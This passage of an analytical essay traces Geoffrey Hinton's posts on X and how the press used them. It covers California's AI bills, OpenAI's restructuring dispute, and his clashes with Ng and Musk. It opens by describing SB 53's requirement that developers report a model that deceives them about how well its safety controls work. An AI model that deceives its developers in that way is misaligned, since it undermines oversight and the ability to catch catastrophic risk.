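One rule in SB 53 bears directly on Hinton's argument about manipulation. If a developer finds a model deceiving it about how well the model's safety controls work, and the deception materially raises the risk of a catastrophe, the developer must tell the state. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* describes this requirement as a world first.

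It is unclear whether Hinton took a position on SB 53. Wiener's release quotes praise from eight supporters, but not from Hinton. One of the eight, Russell, repeated his sandwich shop comparison. The law is weaker than what Hinton had asked for.

Hinton's effect on the 2024 campaign is hard to see. The state Senate had passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1 in May, months before the letter, according to The Markup (2024). The Assembly later passed it by a wide margin. Hinton had written to Governor Newsom twice, but Newsom vetoed the bill. Hinton's name helped make the bill famous outside California. That fame may have made it harder for Newsom to veto the bill and then do nothing, but Newsom's own promise to find another way was probably at least as important in creating the working group.

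### The posts of 28 April 2025

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, saying it would slow innovation. The next spring, Hinton joined several other supporters of the bill in opposing the company's restructuring. They included Lessig, Russell and staff of the youth-led group Encode, one of the bill's co-sponsors.

The dispute was about who controls OpenAI. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but kept control of it and capped what investors could earn. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. The corporation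 would run the business, and the nonprofit would own shares in it and do charitable work in areas such as health and education.

Hinton posted twice about OpenAI's restructuring on 28 April 2025, and Benzinga (2025) reproduces the posts. In the first, he wrote that he liked OpenAI's mission and wanted "to stop them from completely gutting it". He said he had signed a letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to halt the restructuring, and he tagged their accounts. In the second, he called AGI "the most important and potentially dangerous technology of our time". He wrote that OpenAI had been right that developing it safely needed strong structures and incentives, and was wrong to change them now.

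Neither post mentions extinction, but both follow from the warning he gave about the profit motive when he left Google. If he was right, a company whose controllers may put safety before profit is worth defending, whatever the exact risk of extinction.

### The letter's legal argument

The letter Not for Private Gain (2025) starts from OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which commit the nonprofit to making AGI benefit humanity and rule out private gain. It argues that building AGI is one way to serve that purpose, not the purpose itself. The nonprofit's directors therefore have a fiduciary duty to the public, meaning a legal duty to act in its interest, which the attorneys general can enforce. According to the letter, Delaware law gives a charity's directors no power to take actions that clearly threaten its purpose, even if disinterested directors approve them.

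The directors of a public benefit corporation have a looser duty. They balance the mission against shareholders' interests, and if they do it badly, only shareholders, who have the most to gain from higher profits, can sue. Booth reported in *OpenAI Wants to Go For-Profit. Experts Say Regulators Should Step In* that Russell compared the nonprofit's control to an "off-switch" that OpenAI was proposing to disable.

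The letter also argues that no price could compensate for the loss of control. Its hypothetical example is a nonprofit, founded to make nuclear technology safe, that sells its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spends the money on other good causes. The comparison is emotionally charged, but the legal point seems sound. A charity must use its assets for its own purpose, and a health care foundation, however rich, would not serve the purpose OpenAI's donors gave money for.

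It asked the attorneys general to preserve six safeguards:

- Profit and winning the race to AGI stay subordinate to the mission.
- The leaders of the business have a duty to the mission.
- The attorneys general, among others, can enforce that duty.
- Investors' profits stay capped, with the rest going to benefit humanity.
- OpenAI keeps its promise to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI.
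- AGI, once built, belongs to the nonprofit or a similar body.

### OpenAI's defence and the outcome

OpenAI first replied that the nonprofit would be stronger because it would be rich, and that Anthropic and xAI were also public benefit corporations. This did not address the objection, because neither of those companies had begun as a charity.

On 5 May, a week after Hinton's posts, OpenAI changed its plan and announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Ten days later, its lawyers set out the new plan in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They were replying to a 9 April petition from a coalition of Californian nonprofits, not to the letter Hinton had signed, but the arguments overlap. The nonprofit alone would appoint the corporation's directors, could remove them at any time for any reason, and would have to consent to a sale or a change of mission. The lawyers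 argued that the nonprofit's charitable assets were mainly its shares in the business, and that nobody had diverted them. They noted that Mozilla had long owned the company behind the Firefox browser in the same way.

The letter is strongest on OpenAI's need for money. GPT-3 took over 17,000 times as much computing power to train as GPT-1 had two years earlier, and many potential investors had declined to put money into a structure they found unfamiliar. The letter argued that if OpenAI fell behind, companies with no charitable mission would build AGI, and that this would hardly be better for humanity. Not for Private Gain had already answered this argument. It said OpenAI was a better choice than its rivals because the nonprofit had a duty to the public, so it made no sense to weaken that duty in order to win. I would put it less strongly, since a charity that controls a failed company also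 protects nobody, but OpenAI never showed that investors needed it to remove the mission's legal priority as well as the profit caps.

Critics of the new plan pointed out that the power to dismiss directors does not change their legal duties while they serve. The company's old operating agreement put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit, whereas under the new structure directors would balance the two. No Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been held liable for neglecting its mission, according to *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete. The article also quotes the finance chief of SoftBank, a major investor, as saying that "nothing has really changed". The Not for Private Gain group concluded that five of its six safeguards were still at risk and that the profit caps would be removed. In August 2025 Hinton signed another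 open letter, which asked OpenAI to tell the public what it was giving up.

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025, exactly six months after Hinton's posts. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the corporation's directors and took a stake of about 26% in it. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said she would not object, and her Californian counterpart, Rob Bonta, reached an agreement with the company. Under the terms, the corporation's directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security, and a safety committee of the nonprofit can halt a model's release.

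The outcome met only some of the letter's demands. The attorneys general did not stop the restructuring, and the profit caps are gone. But the nonprofit kept formal control, which the December 2024 plan would have ended, and the mission still comes first on the questions Hinton cares about most. How much these protections matter depends on whether the foundation's board would ever overrule the company, given that most of its members also sit on the corporation's board. The terms may still change, since Musk's separate lawsuit over OpenAI's charitable mission had reached trial by the middle of 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety (2026).

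The campaign probably deserves some credit for the May 2025 change. OpenAI said it made the decision after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general, who had the power to block the deal. The nonprofits' petition, the letter and Musk's lawsuit all challenged the restructuring that spring, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

Hinton's posts deserve very little of the credit. The attorneys general had received the letter on 17 April, eleven days before he posted, and it became public on the 23rd, as Obsolete's *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure* reported. By the 28th, *TIME* and the AP (2025) had covered it. The posts added no new arguments, and OpenAI's lawyers named Musk nearly twenty times in their reply to the other petition but did not mention Hinton. His signature on the letter was more useful because it put a Nobel laureate's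 name in the first reports of a dispute about corporate law.

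## How news outlets use the posts

Most people who learn of Hinton's posts probably do so through news outlets, which decide how much to quote and what to include alongside the quotes. Sometimes he posts because he dislikes how an outlet has used his words.

### Correcting the press

On 1 May 2023, the *New York Times* published an interview with Hinton about his departure from Google. Hinton posted the same day that the reporter, Cade Metz, "implies that I left Google so that I could criticize Google". He wrote that he had actually left so that he could "talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this impacts Google", and that the company had "acted very responsibly".

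It is not obvious which words in the *Times* article Hinton meant. Metz (2023), in *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*, wrote that Hinton had joined "a growing chorus of critics" who say the big AI companies are racing toward danger. Google is one of those companies, so the sentence could leave the impression he objected to. But a photo caption with the article said he was leaving so that he could share his concerns freely, which is close to his own version. According to Hypebeast's *"Godfather of AI" Resigns From Role At Google*, he had also told the paper that Google was a "proper steward" of AI until Microsoft's new search engine threatened its main business. A reader could reasonably take that "until" as criticism. Hypebeast overstated the post when it wrote that it refuted parts of the *Times* report, because Hinton disputed only what the paper implied about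 his motive.

News outlets quickly picked up Hinton's correction. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported it in the second paragraph, before anything from the interview. The Californian television station KERO ran a CNN story, *AI pioneer quits Google to warn about the technology's 'dangers'*, with Hinton's version of his motive in the subheading. The timing must have helped, because other newsrooms were still writing their own stories and the post gave them something from Hinton that was not in the *Times*.

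The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson criticised Hinton over the same post in *Warnings from AI's 'godfather' should have come sooner*, finding it telling that he had hurried to clear Google. She argued that his warning would have done more good several years earlier, when researchers with no retirement to fall back on were raising the alarm. One of them, Meredith Whittaker, spent thousands of dollars on lawyers after helping to organise a walkout of 20,000 Google employees in 2018. By Olson's account, Google later fired Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell after they released a paper on the risks of large language models. Olson granted that Google had held back its own language model, LaMDA, for two years to make it safer, but thought that, given its history of stifling internal criticism, the company had behaved only partly responsibly. She also recalled a 2015 *New Yorker* article in which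 Hinton discussed how politicians could use AI to terrorise people and said he carried on with the research because "the prospect of discovery is too sweet".

Hinton declined to respond to Olson's questions. His closest answers came in remarks he made elsewhere that week. O'Brien reported for the Associated Press (AP) that Hinton said he had no real regrets, explaining, "Until very recently, I thought this existential crisis was a long way off." On CNN he said that the earlier critics' concerns were not as "existentially serious" as the idea of machines taking over.

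That explains why he did not warn of extinction sooner, but not why he was silent about bias or misuse, which did not depend on superhuman AI. By 2015 he already foresaw some misuse. Olson's complaint that he spoke up late therefore seems fair for bias and misuse, but much less fair for extinction. Her reading of the post is less convincing, because someone who wants to warn about a whole technology has good reason to say he isn't attacking one company, whether or not he likes that company.

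Apparently around the same time, Hinton complained on X about a "dishonest" headline from the CBC, Canada's public broadcaster. The headline reported his warning that AI could wipe out humans, then added, "In the meantime, there's money to be made". Hinton wrote that a journalist had said the part about money, "but you wouldn't know that".

Hinton was right to object. The headline named one speaker and ran two sentences together, so nearly every reader would attribute both to him, and together they make him sound as if he doesn't mean the warning. The mistake was also easy to believe. O'Brien reported that Hinton had investments in Cohere, a Toronto company that builds language models, and planned to keep them because the models had helpful uses in medicine and elsewhere. It is unclear whether the CBC changed the headline or whether any other outlet reported the complaint.

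### The exchange with Ng

On 31 October 2023, Hinton replied to Ng's accusation that big technology companies were spreading fear of extinction. Three outlets used his reply in quite different ways.

SiliconANGLE covered Ng's interview that evening and quoted Hinton's reply only in the last paragraph, after Elon Musk's remark that the danger came from supercomputer clusters costing billions, "not some startup in a garage".

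A day later, Business Insider reported on the quarrel itself, using the phrase "huge fight" in its headline and writing that Hinton "shot back" and "doubled down". The article also included Yann LeCun's reply to Hinton and a post by Whittaker, by then president of the messaging app Signal, who called the belief in existential risk a "quasi-religious ideology" that big companies were using to promote their products.

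VentureBeat relied most heavily on X. It traced the exchange through the researchers' posts and articles, and embedded some posts without quoting them, so parts of its story won't make sense if X stops displaying them. It also reported two posts that make a huge fight between the researchers seem less likely. Ng had shared a photo from a party for Hinton's retirement from Google, and LeCun had shared one of himself with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with a caption about disagreeing and still being good friends.

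The posts were sharp, so Business Insider's framing isn't false. But Hinton had written only two sentences, both about his own motives, and no reporter could have used them to explain why he thinks AI might kill everyone. VentureBeat partly made up for this by looking beyond X to Bengio's newspaper article and the paper on safety budgets that Bengio and Hinton had co-written. Its readers at least learned what the worried side wanted, which wasn't clear from the retorts.

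### Musk and the Royal Society

On 2 March 2025 Hinton posted that the Royal Society, of which he has been a fellow since 1998, should expel Elon Musk, the owner of X. He wrote that his reason was the "huge damage" Musk was doing to American scientific institutions, not Musk's conspiracy theories or "Nazi salutes" (Musk denied making any). Musk was then in charge of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office. "Now let’s see if he really believes in free speech," Hinton added. Musk replied that "only craven, insecure fools" care about awards and memberships, and asked which of his actions needed correcting.

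Hogg had a story in *Fortune* the next morning with Musk's insult in the headline. It also covered the two men's history, including how Hinton made up an excuse to end a call about a safety advisory board because Musk "started rambling". Times Higher Education's *Elon Musk survives Royal Society expulsion bid* (2025) reported on the fellows' meeting and quoted the exchange at the end. That gives a better idea of Hinton's part in the affair, since he was a late and famous addition to the protest. Two fellows had already resigned, and more than 3,400 scientists and academics had signed an open letter by the biologist Stephen Curry.

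More than 150 fellows met on 3 March and took no action against Musk, as Fortune's *Elon Musk spared by Royal Society after 150 members meet* (2025) also reported. Later that month the Society ruled out disciplinary proceedings. Its governing council thought that judging the "views and actions of fellows", especially political ones, "could do more harm than good", according to NDTV, which cites the *Guardian*. The council discussed Musk again on 1 October, after his comments about immigration, and again declined to act, according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society will not expel Musk over anti-immigration comments*. The president said that day that the Society should not discipline fellows for their social and political views, though it would criticise those who acted against its values (Royal Society, 2025). The affair, which *Critique of comments by the President of the Royal Society*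 (2026) calls a "zombie issue", came up again in January 2026, when the new president, Paul Nurse, said that Musk should stay even though his company's image generator had produced sexualised pictures of minors.

The October statement does not fully address Hinton's argument, which concerned Musk's actions in a government job rather than his opinions. The March reasoning also covers actions, so it does address the argument. There is no sign that Hinton's post affected either decision.

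Eight weeks after the Musk exchange, on 28 April, Hinton published his two posts against OpenAI's restructuring. They seem to have attracted less coverage than the exchange, although control of a technology he thinks could end humanity is a much larger matter than Musk's fellowship. The financial news site Benzinga based a story on the posts. *Fortune* ran an article about Hinton that day, but Nolan drew on a CBS television interview in which Hinton compared AI to a tiger cub. The article appeared early in the morning, possibly before Hinton had posted.

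The Musk post probably got more coverage because it involved a celebrity, an insult and a meeting the next day, while the OpenAI posts repeated the request made in a letter that had been public since the 23rd. Two cases can't establish this, but they suggest that the coverage a post gets is a poor guide to how much it matters, even to Hinton.

### Checking a headline

Benzinga described Hinton as backing Musk in the headline of its story on the OpenAI posts. The claim is plausible because Musk was suing OpenAI over the same restructuring, but it is worth checking.

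The obvious place to start is the posts, and neither of them mentions Musk.

Hinton had also commented on Musk's part in the dispute. In the AP's story on the letter, published five days earlier, he said he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk". Broadband Breakfast's (2025) summary of the story attributes the remark only to "an AI pioneer", which could mean Hinton or Stuart Russell, another signatory, because the article describes both that way. The full text attributes it to a statement Hinton made on Wednesday 23 April. A second copy of the same article, AP News' *Ex-OpenAI workers ask California and Delaware AGs to block for-profit conversion* (2025), has the same wording and attribution, which rules out a copying error but is not independent confirmation.

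The headline was wrong about the campaign Hinton was posting about, and nearly the reverse of what he had said. It did have some basis, since Hogg wrote that in December 2024 Hinton had put aside his differences with Musk and publicly backed the lawsuit. The AP reported that some of the letter's signatories also supported the lawsuit, while others distrusted Musk because he runs a rival AI company. An accurate headline would have said that Hinton opposed a restructuring that Musk was also fighting. Hogg's claim should also be checked against what Hinton said that December, because Hinton may have wanted a court to stop OpenAI without wanting to help Musk.

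### Posts and interviews

The major Hinton stories of autumn 2026 came from interviews. He spoke to the *Guardian* in Toronto for an article published on 13 October, and Constantin wrote up Hinton's answers to Jensen Huang three days later. TechRadar took its headline about never developing AI from another *Guardian* interview, published on 3 November.

In the November interview, Hinton also warned of an AI "Chernobyl". By the next morning, the Danish newspaper B.T. had reported the warning under a headline that included "We will see Chernobyl" in Danish (Madsen, 2026, *AI-godfather slår alarm*). Landymore (2026) gave a fuller account on 7 November in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*. Hinton expected AI agents, alone or directed by people, to attack an energy system "either later this year or next year" and cause a power failure big enough to bring down the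 financial system or the grid for a long time. He did not necessarily mean a nuclear accident. He said people could recover from the attack and that it would make world leaders take notice.

This forecast is easier to test than most of his, because it will be wrong if nothing of the kind happens by the end of 2027. Without the explanation that came with it, readers might think "Chernobyl" referred to a nuclear reactor, or take it as a prediction of extinction.

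Later in November, Hinton told Kennedy in a Channel 4 News interview that there was a "significant chance" of AI exterminating humanity. In June, *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) had used a conference talk as its starting point. Reporters have good reasons to prefer such occasions, because they can ask Hinton what he means, and other outlets must credit the one that interviewed him.

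Most of the posts that made news added to stories already under way. Hinton was responding to a newspaper profile in May 2023 and to Ng's interview that October. The Royal Society had already called its meeting when he posted in March 2025, and the OpenAI letter was already public when he posted in April. Hogg's article comes closest to a story that started on X, but it also depended on Musk's reply and on the meeting.

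These cases are only a selection, and there seems to be no systematic count of the sources news outlets use when they quote Hinton. The selection probably understates how often outlets use his posts. Articles based on interviews tend to have his name in the headline, which makes them easy to find in a search, while an article like SiliconANGLE's, which has a post in its last paragraph, is easy to miss. A proper count would involve checking every article that quotes him over a year or so and recording whether each quotation came from X, an interview, a talk or a letter.
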